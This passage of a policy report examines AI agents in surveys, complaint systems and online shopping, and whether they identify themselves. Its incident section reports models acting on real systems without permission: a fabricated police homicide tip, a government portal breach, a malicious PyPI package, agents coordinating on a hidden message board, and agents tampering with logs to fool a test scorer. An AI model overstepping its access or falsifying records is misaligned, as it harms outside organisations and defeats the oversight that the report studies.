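Work from 2026 suggests that off-the-shelf agents are less capable than Westwood's. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), some browser agents refused to take surveys because the questions called for personal opinions. Others were detectable, for instance because they pasted in answers instead of typing them. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that agents still planned badly and gave wrong answers, although some passed visual tests because the page's code contained the solution. It warns that defences may weaken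 as models improve, and raises the question of whether some surveys should return to face-to-face interviews.

Even a few agents can distort a survey about a rare harm. Suppose 2% of people have paid for a subscription they couldn't cancel, and a survey collects 1,000 answers, 950 from people and 50 from agents. Nineteen of the people say it happened to them. So do ten of the agents, which answer as plausible customers they have invented. The survey's estimate is then 2.9% instead of 2%. The same ten false answers would matter much less if the question were about something half the population had experienced.

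*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) distinguishes three uses of AI: polishing a person's own answer, generating answers for them, and having an agent complete the whole survey. A polished answer may still describe a real experience, so a researcher who discards every answer that reads like AI could lose honest participants, including people writing in a second language.

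### What the remedies can fix

Asking people whether they used AI failed at curl, but *A Penny for Your Prompts* found a similar question surprisingly effective in surveys and recommends it. The results may differ because bug reporters who admitted using AI risked losing a reward, while survey participants may have had less reason to lie.

Verifying identity makes it harder to invent complainants. The CFPB now checks an email address and a mobile number when someone opens an account, and plans to check postal addresses. Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity because it lets an agency limit how many requests each person makes. Mozilla's proposed anonymous credentials could enforce such a limit without requiring people to give their names, though a complaint about someone's own bank account needs a name anyway. Neither method stops a credit repair firm from filing for real customers,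 or shows whether an AI agent wrote the complaint.

The CFPB also tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting company before they complain to the regulator, and requires third parties to disclose their involvement. The first rule follows the procedure in American credit law, but it also means that the company responsible for a problem gets the earliest evidence of it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls complaints "a critical early warning system" for state authorities and objects to obstacles that keep people from filing them. It is unclear whether the disclosure rule applies to a personal agent, which Perplexity considers the customer's tool rather than a third party.

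Charging for complaints has the best evidence. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that new cases fell from 73,700 in July to September 2024 to 46,300 a year later, after it began charging professional representatives but not consumers. The cases that representatives still brought were more likely to succeed. In its later figures, representatives withdrew or abandoned 19% of their complaints, down from more than a third. The fee seems to have removed mostly weak cases, but it wouldn't affect someone whose own agent writes 200 pages for free.

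A refundable deposit could discourage careless bug reports without ending the reward. Suppose a project pays £500 for a real flaw, and someone sends reports that each have a 1% chance of being right. The sender gains £5 per report on average. If the sender also loses a £20 deposit whenever a report is wrong, that becomes an average loss of £14.80. A careful researcher who is right 60% of the time still expects to gain £292 per report. But a student might not have £20 to spare, and a project that keeps the deposits has a reason to reject reports. A deposit on complaints against a bank would shut out some of the people who had just lost money.

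Forms with short boxes and fixed choices keep complaints to a manageable length and make them easier to sort. But they also hide the stylistic clues that AI was involved and leave less room to describe a problem the form's designers didn't foresee. A form could keep one open text box and ask separately who noticed the fault and whether an agent worked around it.

Random follow-up interviews would check the quality of the count more directly, although the CFPB's announced changes don't include them. Suppose a regulator receives the 5,400 complaints from the earlier example and phones 200 of the complainants, chosen at random. If 150 can confirm the problem, then probably about 3,700 to 4,400 of the complaints were filed for people who know about the problem. The interviewers would need to check the other 50 people's bills, since an agent may have correctly reported a charge that its user never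 noticed. Refusals would make the estimate less certain.

Interviews are much less useful when agents hide faults. With 40 complaints, the regulator would have to phone the shop's customers at random instead. If the shop has 100,000 customers and each fault affected a different one, only 1,000 know that anything went wrong, so 400 calls would reach about four of them. Customers can't describe the 8,000 faults their agents worked around. Evidence of those faults is in the operators' records, and perhaps in the shop's own error logs.

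## Whether agents will identify themselves when it costs them access

When a service's log includes an agent's name, an overseer can work out which operator to ask for the fuller record. Whether an agent identifies itself is mostly up to its operator, and in 2026 several large services refused access to agents they recognised.

### What a label costs

Suppose an operator gains a value *V* from each finished task, in fees or in customers who stay. A service lets a labelled agent finish with probability *p*, and an agent that hides with probability *q*. It catches a hiding agent with probability *d*, which costs the operator *L*, perhaps through a block on all its users or a lawsuit. The operator does better to identify its agent, or at least no worse, when

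*pV* ≥ *qV* − *dL*.

With *V* = 10, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.9, the labelled agent earns an average of 6 per task and the hidden one earns 9 before penalties, so the expected penalty, *dL*, has to reach 3 to offset the difference. If the service catches one hidden agent in ten, the penalty for each has to be 30, three times the value of the task. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be 300.

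Services can also raise *p* instead of punishing anyone. Suppose 40 of every 100 labelled tasks fail: 20 because CAPTCHAs delay the agent until it gives up, 10 because the checkout rejects its payment as suspicious, and 10 for other reasons. Agents that hide their identity fail only for those other reasons.

| What a labelled agent gets | *p* | Penalty needed (*dL*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 3 |
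| Payment approval | 0.7 | 2 |
| Faster service, without CAPTCHAs | 0.8 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0 |

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for registered agents could help with payment. Amazon Web Services rents out an agent browser that can sign its requests. Since October 2025, the company has promoted signing as a way to meet fewer CAPTCHAs.

The calculation leaves out competition between operators. Someone whose labelled agent can't buy from a favourite shop may switch to one that doesn't identify itself, so the operator could lose a customer and not just one task. An operator can also label its agent only on sites that welcome agents and hide it elsewhere. An overseer who counted labelled requests would then find agents mainly on the services that accept them.

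Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that "incentives are aligned" because users want to automate tasks, agents want to succeed and sites want customers. It identifies the obstacle as anti-abuse software, which treats agents as "guilty by association" because so much automated traffic is harmful. If that were the whole problem, a reliable label would raise *p* as soon as the software could read it.

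### Amazon blocks Muse and Grok Bot

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, in early September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store from the service, and Meta refused. Amazon blocked the agent on 20 September, as Bishop (2026) reported that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

According to DoNews, Amazon gave three reasons: Meta hadn't told Amazon about the agent beforehand, Muse didn't identify itself when it browsed, and it seemed to collect and keep customers' login details. Amazon didn't consider the customer's permission enough. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which usually need an arrangement with the restaurant or airline.

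Meta responded to the security concern by saying that Muse never sees a user's password or payment details directly. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) explains that the agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with the login details in separate secure storage. That protects them from the AI model, but Meta still holds them, so it doesn't fully answer Amazon's complaint. Neely's *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (2026) paraphrases Meta as also arguing that a shop that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer using it.

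A site can use robots.txt, the file that states its rules for bots, to exclude a particular bot only if that bot has a name. Meta's Muse had no name to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026).

Identifying itself probably wouldn't have gained Muse access to Amazon, which had already excluded agents that did so. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had quietly added more OpenAI bots to its robots.txt file. ChatGPT could then no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*. By October 2026, the file also listed Anthropic's Claude-User and Google's shopping agent. As Digiday points out, robots.txt works only if bots obey it. A bot that identifies itself and obeys the file loses access at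 once, while Muse, which did not identify itself, could shop at Amazon until Amazon stopped it by other means.

For these agents, *p* at Amazon is close to zero, so with *V* = 10 and *q* = 0.9, the expected penalty for hiding would have to reach 9 before an agent did better by labeling itself. Amazon's treatment of named bots supports Perplexity's suspicion that Amazon would use a label to keep an agent out.

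On 15 October, a user of Grok Bot, xAI's personal agent, posted a screenshot of a similar refusal. In it, Amazon told the user that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent broke the terms they had accepted. The user also had a bot for Amazon returns and no longer knew what to do with it. Amazon explained the Muse block publicly, but the evidence for this one comes from users.

Musk told users to have Grok Bot buy elsewhere, where it could find cheaper goods, and suggested that he might start a competitor to Amazon. He also promised that SpaceX would cover users' losses if the agent bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details. That promise might reassure customers, but it doesn't help shops identify which visitors are agents. 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the investor Paul Graham, who sees Amazon's ban as the one opening that could help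 its rivals grow quickly.

### Which services let agents in

Other services have chosen very differently. The table is based mainly on Yildirim's *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) and Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes reporting by The Verge.

| Service | What it did about agents in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shopify, which hosts online shops | Let compatible agents search more than a billion products, fill a basket and pay |
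| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Admitted Muse under partnerships with Meta |
| Yelp | Admitted only agents that pay for its data licensing programme |
| Chewy, Neiman Marcus | Blocked some agents |
| Kohl's, and Tapestry, which owns Coach | Didn't let agents complete purchases |
| Delta Air Lines | Didn't let agents buy tickets |
| The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods | Announced that it would make it harder for agents to log in, fill a basket or check out |
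| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Blocked agents from customers' accounts |
| Amazon | Blocked Muse; users also reported blocks on Grok Bot, OpenAI's dots and an agent called Instinct |

Where the terms are known, agents got in through a partnership, a payment or an interface that the service built for them. Identification helps a service recognise its partner's agent, but no service in the table is known to admit agents just because they identify themselves. Meta could negotiate with Walmart because more than ten million people had set up Muse agents by late October. A student who built their own agent would have nothing to offer Yelp, however well the agent identified itself.

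Advertising explains part of the division. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers like Amazon to protect the human attention they sell to advertisers and use to promote extra purchases. Shopify mostly earns money by selling software and payment services to shops, so an agent's order is worth as much to it as any other. Even so, Shopify once had code on its sites to keep agents out, according to MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents*. Companies can also become stricter. eBay had added no rules against AI bots to its robots.txt file by August 2025, but Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* later described it as moving to stop independent agents from completing purchases.

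Banks have a better reason for caution, since an agent that misreads an instruction could move a customer's savings. The RealReal also had a specific reason. It reserves an item for 20 minutes when a customer puts it in the basket, and reporters at The Verge used Muse to keep items reserved for hours, so nobody else could buy them. The shop could instead limit how often each account may reserve the same item. That would also stop a patient person or a simple script, and the shop wouldn't need to know which customers use agents.

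Sites sometimes refuse agents by accident. Neely notes that agents can trigger systems that sites built to stop fraud and bulk copying. Google's argument fits these cases well, because a site that recognised the agent would have served it. But the argument doesn't fit Amazon, which recognised ChatGPT's bots by name and excluded them.

### What operators do in practice

OpenAI is the clearest example of a large operator that signs its agents' requests. When Google documented its hosted agent in spring 2026, it described signing as an experiment.

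*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest survey of disclosure and covers 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check. Six used strings like Chrome's and connections that made them resemble a person's browser. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

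The index relies largely on public documents, so an agent might disclose more than its operator has written down. It also predates Muse, Grok Bot and dots. But a website needs published details to verify the name an agent gives, and those details were missing for most of the 30 agents.

Bots followed the rules in robots.txt files 98.5% of the time on the more than 5,000 websites that Known Agents measured in the summer of 2026, but most of these bots weren't AI agents. Search engines' crawlers made up 22.8% of the bot traffic, and crawlers that help websites rank higher in searches made up another 19.7%. AI assistants that fetch pages to answer a question accounted for 3.8%, and agents that drive a browser weren't among the 15 most active types. Search engines also have a strong reason to obey, because they need websites' goodwill for years.

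*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, presented to the IETF in July 2025, gives more direct evidence about assistants. The researchers tested 21 assistants from smaller outside developers on their own site, and only two downloaded robots.txt, so the other 19 couldn't have followed its rules. Instead of relying on the file, 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked AI-related bots. These results are more than a year old, and they concern programs that fetch pages, not agents that place orders.

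Site owners wrote these files mainly for crawlers, and people who see an agent as its user's tool, like a browser, would not expect it to read them. A low compliance rate among agents could therefore reflect disagreement about whether the rule applies to them, as well as a willingness to break it.

Without signatures, anyone can use a reputable bot's name. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years*, found that the largest "AI crawler" on his own site was a credential scanner, a program that hunts for exposed passwords and keys, using a nonprofit's name. Trusting the label would have let the scanner in, while blocking it might also have shut out the nonprofit's real crawler. One website can't show how common such fakes are, but the case shows why counts of named bots are unreliable. If the nonprofit had signed its own requests and the site had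 known to expect a signature, the lack of one would have exposed the scanner.

### Agents that have no company behind them

Meta can sign for Muse because Muse runs on Meta's computers. Many local agents aren't run by a company. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own machine with free agent software such as OpenClaw, so the user is also the operator. The model's developer doesn't see the requests and usually doesn't know that this copy exists.

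Some local agents send their questions to a company's model over the internet, so that company may hold part of the record. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no model company holds any of it. Developers could give the agent software a default name, but if the code is open, a user can delete the line that sets it. They could also put a signing key in every copy, but a signature would prove nothing because everyone would have the key.

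Penalties work badly against private users. If a shop catches a user's agent once in a hundred visits, then on the earlier figures the penalty would have to be 300, or thirty times the value of the task. A shop can close the account of someone buying a £40 kettle, but that would hardly do them so much harm. The same rule would influence a large operator such as Meta far more, because it has a reputation and a great deal of other business to lose.

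Google's slides anticipated agents that people host themselves, and wanted a mechanism that would give those agents a reason to take part too. Several options remain:

- The user can sign with a personal key. A different key for each site would let a shop recognise a returning agent without helping shops combine their records. A new key has no reputation, though, so the shop might treat it like a stranger.
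- The agent can present an anonymous credential of the kind Mozilla proposes, once sites accept them, though this wouldn't label it as an agent.
- The shop can set limits on accounts, payments and reservations that apply to everyone.
- The shop can keep a good record of each order and send the customer a signed receipt. An investigator could then establish what happened on the account even without knowing what software was involved.

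The last two options are the most dependable because they don't rely on the agent's honesty. They protect the shop and help to settle disputes, but researchers can't use them to count how many customers use local agents. For that, researchers will probably need surveys or volunteers who agree to have their devices studied.

### What happened when phone companies had to sign calls

The United States has already tried compulsory signatures on telephone calls. Fraudsters often make a call appear to come from a local number, much as a bot copies another bot's name. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers using a pair of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, gave large companies until 30 June 2021 to apply the standards on the internet-based parts of their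 networks. Many smaller companies had until 2022 or 2023.

The caller's phone company signs the call and gives it one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a C means only that it knows where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may use the result when deciding whether to block the call or mark it as likely spam.

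Several years after the first deadline, most calls still arrived without a signature. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found signatures on roughly 40% of the calls that reached their destination in its 2024 and 2025 measurements. Older equipment is a major cause, because a call loses its signature when it passes through a network without internet technology. A valid signature also doesn't mean that a call is wanted, since a phone company can correctly sign a nuisance call from a customer it knows.

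The evidence on unwanted calls is mixed. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50.5 billion automated calls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, so fraudulent calls could have fallen even though the total rose. Complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission fell from about 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 2 million in 2024. Stricter enforcement may have helped, but blocking software also reduces complaints because people don't report calls they never notice. Signatures did not, at least, greatly reduce the total number of automated calls.

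The system did give the regulator a way to raise *L*. Phone companies must register their plans for stopping illegal calls, and other companies must refuse traffic from any company the FCC removes from the register. Removal nearly shuts down a business that carries calls, and the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies in August 2025.

No equivalent exists for agents. A caller needs a phone company, which the regulator can find and punish, but an agent needs only an internet connection. Internet providers can't vouch for an agent, because they carry encrypted requests and can't see whether software or a person produced them. Phone numbers also come from a managed supply, whereas anyone can register a new web domain in minutes.

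Callers and shopping agents differ even more in their incentives to identify themselves. A pharmacy that signs its reminder calls with STIR/SHAKEN makes them less likely to look like spam, and the signature doesn't reveal that the caller is a machine. Signing therefore raises an honest caller's *p*. A label can lower an honest shopping agent's *p*, because the shop may want to exclude agents whether they behave well or not. If a rule forced Meta and OpenAI to label their agents but let every shop refuse them, some of their users could switch to local agents, which nobody can force to sign.

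## Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026, and from what records

When an agent carries no label, an overseer depends on the operator to keep records and read them. In several incidents in 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted on outside systems without permission, mostly during tests or internal work. Where the evidence is good, the operator had a detailed log. The affected services often heard nothing for months.

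### A homicide tip in the spam folder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on their website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The sender recalled "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page gave no description of a suspect. The sender also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

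Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reconstructs the case from Anthropic's report, police statements and press coverage. In an automated test, the model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out sending forms.

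The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic noticed the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and called the police nine or ten days later. Press reports date the call to 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The public learned of the tip on 9 October.

The police called the delay "unacceptable". They saw no sign of a breach, but objected that an AI system had presented a made-up statement as coming from someone who knew about a killing. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but a detective who spent a day on the lead would still have wasted that time.

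The spam filter saved the police that day of work, but it also put a fabricated witness statement in with the junk, where hardly anyone would look for evidence about AI agents. If the model had made up a name and a phone number, the statement might well have got through, and the police could hardly have told from the text that software had written it. A data centre's IP address in the log would have been a hint, but tip lines often avoid keeping IP addresses so that witnesses can stay anonymous.

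### Who noticed first

The table sets this case beside others from the same year. "Unclear" marks a point that the accounts discussed below leave open.

| Affected party, date and operator | Who noticed first | From which record | Time until someone noticed | When the affected party heard | Could its own logs have shown an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 7–13 July, OpenAI | Unclear; Hugging Face published first | Unclear | About nine days at most | Unclear | Unclear |
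| Australian Medicare data portal, 18 June, OpenAI | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Almost three months later | Unclear |
| Three organisations, from April, Anthropic | Anthropic | Test transcripts | About three months for the earliest | From 27 July | Unclear; the two reached by 30 July had noticed nothing |
| Further outside systems, January, Anthropic | Anthropic | Test transcripts | About seven months | By 9 September | Unclear |
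| Philadelphia police, 18 July, Anthropic | Anthropic (a filter had flagged the tip as spam) | Probably test transcripts | 72 days | 7 or 8 October | Probably not from the text |
| US visa forms, May and August, Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 9 October | Unclear |
| Three companies' websites, May, Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; public in September | Unclear | Unclear |
| People and organisations outside a British government test, UK AI Security Institute | Apparently the institute | Unclear | Unclear; public on 4 August | Unclear | Unclear |

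Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed the incident before OpenAI, the operator, did. Beardslee's *Episode II* puts that disclosure two weeks before Anthropic's 30 July announcement, or around 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. This order doesn't prove that Hugging Face noticed first, because OpenAI may have known, or even warned Hugging Face, before either company published anything. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because, unlike a police tip line, it employs engineers who work with AI every day.

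Anthropic searched for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had detected anything. The transcripts existed before this review, and Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed them, or the network logs, more thoroughly.

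In one of these incidents, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI would have removed the malware whoever had written it, and the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. Anthropic identified its own model weeks or months later and then informed PyPI.

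The Australian case is the clearest example of an operator that knew about an incident and was slow to report it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, while researching public spending on medicines for an internal task. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that officials heard about it almost three months later. The agents hadn't reached anyone's medical records. Australia's prime minister made the breaches public on 23 September, and six days later OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have done more to notify the government in the days after discovering them.

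Bot Mutiny, summarising The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three companies during a security test in May, and that Google didn't disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Google says the model stopped each time. Meta confirmed to CNN in August that one of its models had entered another company's system during testing, but that confirmation doesn't show who noticed or how.

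Less is certain about the visa forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that also covers the Philadelphia tip, says that Claude submitted a "sensitive form" on a real website when it shouldn't have. It names none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies the recipient as the State Department and counts 20 incomplete applications. If that is correct, clerks may have seen some of them and assumed that the applicants had given up.

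### What the operators could reconstruct

Once an operator investigated, it had far richer records than a victim could have collected. Anthropic could establish what each model had done over runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and what evidence it had at each step. It could also restart a model from a chosen point with the evidence changed to see whether it would act differently, which no victim could have done from its own server log. Anthropic published the results in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

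Outsiders also learned a good deal when an operator let them investigate. OpenAI gave three people access for six days, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the total at more than 70,000 messages and says that 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face could have studied what reached its own machines, but not how the agents had planned the attack.

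The investigators worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, which beSpacific (2026) republished. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

### Where the operators' records fell short

Records on this scale are hard to search. Anthropic's July review used AI agents to search the transcripts, but missed a set that turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. People spending five minutes on each would have needed about 767,000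 hours, or more than 400 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, though it relies on one Claude model to recognise what another had done.

The records can also be false. The METR team found that agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the software that scored their test. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. An investigator who doesn't check such a transcript against another source could describe events that never happened. The hash chains and outside witnesses discussed earlier mostly guard against an operator who rewrites its log afterwards. In this case the agents themselves tried to tamper with the logs, so the software that writes the record has to be somewhere they can't access.

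Even an accurate transcript can mislead readers about why a model acted. In July Anthropic judged from its models' written reasoning that they had attacked real systems because they believed everything was part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. The models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also tested new software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The software would have missed the PyPI case because it too treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true. Anthropic also cautions that models don't always put everything they are thinking into their written reasoning.

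An operator's log may also have gaps that the operator hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled safety filters on conversations with outside contractors for eleven months. The setting also switched off logging. Anthropic could still count the conversations, so some record of them survived, but whatever that logging would have recorded is missing.

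Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated review of transcripts and a live classifier that alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### What would have shortened the delay

The delay has two parts, the time until somebody notices an incident and the time from then until the affected party hears of it. In Philadelphia, the first part took 72 days and the second about nine. Anthropic took up to three months to notice the three incidents it found in July, and the two organisations it could reach heard three days later. In Australia, the second part was too long by OpenAI's own account. The proposals for restoring oversight address different parts of the delay.

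Signed requests would probably have helped most in Philadelphia. If Anthropic's test software had signed what it sent, the police website could have refused forms from agents or set them aside, and the tip would have caused no delay. The police would have had to set this up beforehand, and it wouldn't work on agents that don't sign. The website would also need a way to accept a legitimate tip from an agent acting for a frightened witness.

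In Australia, a signature would have put OpenAI's name in the portal's log on 18 June. Someone would still have had to find the activity suspicious, but they would then have known whom to contact. If Cross's account is right, a signature would also have shown a clerk puzzled by half-finished visa applications whom to contact.

Signatures would have helped much less in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believed that those models had no internet access, so it had no reason to give them a way to identify themselves to websites. An operator could have its network equipment sign all outgoing traffic, but traffic that took an unexpected route would still go unsigned. And two victims hadn't noticed anything, so they wouldn't have read a name in their logs.

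Receipts, which the affected service signs, would have gone to the agent's user. In these tests the user was Anthropic, which probably already had a transcript showing that the model had sent the tip. A second record of the same event doesn't help a company that hasn't read the first, but software can check a receipt much more easily than a 30-hour transcript. In a test that is supposed to be sealed, a receipt from any outside service means that something has gone wrong, and nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning. An ordinary log of outgoing connections could raise the same alarm without the service's cooperation and without the agent presenting a token, which an intruder has no reason to do.

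A contact address for an agent's operator only helps a service that has noticed something. Hugging Face might have found one useful between discovering the intrusion and learning whose agents were behind it. Three days after first trying, Anthropic still hadn't reached the third organisation among its victims. A security contact published on that organisation's website might have saved that time.

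Most of the known delay came from operators that hadn't read the evidence they had, or had read it and hadn't passed it on. Identification can't fix either problem, but monitoring can help operators read the evidence, and a duty to report incidents might get them to pass it on.

### The cases that nobody found

This table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and somebody published. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and that it has asked the companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst. Operators appear so often in the "who noticed" column partly because they chose to search for incidents and publish them. An operator that never searches adds no rows to the table, and its victims may be as unaware of the incidents as Anthropic's were.

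A regulator could estimate how many incidents went unnoticed by using a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose operators report 20 incidents in a year, services independently report six, and two appear on both lists. The operators found a third of the incidents that the services reported. If they also found a third of all incidents, there were about 60. The two lists together contain 24 different incidents, so about 36 went unnoticed.

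The estimate assumes that the two sides notice incidents independently, but both are more likely to notice a dramatic intrusion than a stray form, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also needs lists from both sides that someone can match, but in 2026 most of the public detail came from the operators. If services rarely recognise an agent, their list will be nearly empty, and a regulator can't tell whether that means few incidents or poor detection.

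Records of tests may also last longer than records of consumer use. A company that tests its own model can keep the whole transcript, and no customer can ask it to delete anything. If a consumer's agent had broken into a system in January and the user had deleted the chat that month, the screenshots would have been gone by about the start of May under OpenAI's 90-day limit for its earlier agent mode. That is about three months before Anthropic found its January case. An operator may have no transcripts to search if it retains nothing for its business customers or if its users run agents on their own machines.

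Some differences favour consumer use. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests without the safeguards its products have, and says the classifiers on one product would have blocked the three incidents it announced in July. A consumer's agent also has a user who may wonder why an order for a kettle led to a message from the police, whereas nobody was waiting for the result of the task in Philadelphia. But users can only question what the agent reports back, and they have no reason to investigate if the kettle arrives, even if the agent did something wrong along the way.

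## What the law requires and who may see the records

The EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI deal mainly with what an AI system must disclose to the people it talks to and what its maker must report to a regulator. Neither law requires an agent to identify itself to a website that no person is watching, or requires an operator to tell a police force or a software registry that its agent has acted there without permission.

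### Logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. An agent's operator may be its provider, its deployer or both.

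Shopping isn't a high-risk use, so the law doesn't require these logs for the kettle buyer's agent. It does require them for a hiring agent, but the six-month minimum is too short to catch the slowly emerging bias that worried Chan and colleagues. By the time the bias showed, a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of the evidence.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public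 authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Whom an agent has to tell

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. In non-binding guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets the article as requiring an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A shop assistant who gets a message from an agent would then know that an AI wrote it and which customer the agent is acting for, but not necessarily which company runs the agent.

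The article requires this disclosure only where the agent interacts directly with a person. If the agent emails the shop to ask how loud a kettle is and an employee reads the email, it has to say that it is an AI. If it then pays through an automated checkout, there is probably nobody to tell. The guidelines also exclude behind-the-scenes calls between AI systems when the output isn't meant to reach a person, though an ordinary checkout may not be an AI system.

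Online forms fall in between. When a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will meet a person, the guidelines expect the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such a meeting is reasonably likely. A police tip form is meant for detectives, so an agent that fills one in for a European customer should probably disclose that it is an AI. Consumer Reports' price-checking bot could read a shop's pages without disclosing this, but might need to if it wrote to the shop's staff.

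A disclosure that satisfies Article 50 may be useless for counting agents, and vice versa. According to the guidelines, a machine-readable mark that people can't see isn't enough on its own, so a Web Bot Auth signature, which only the server reads, would fail. A sentence in an email would pass but would never appear in the shop's traffic figures. The guidelines suggest, as an optional example, that EU digital identity wallets could hold signed statements about an agent's identity and permissions, which both people and software could check.

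The rule also covers free and open-source agents, but it exempts suppliers of components, such as a model or a toolkit, that don't amount to an AI system. If someone builds a private agent from such components, the user may be the only party an authority can pursue.

### Incident reports go to regulators

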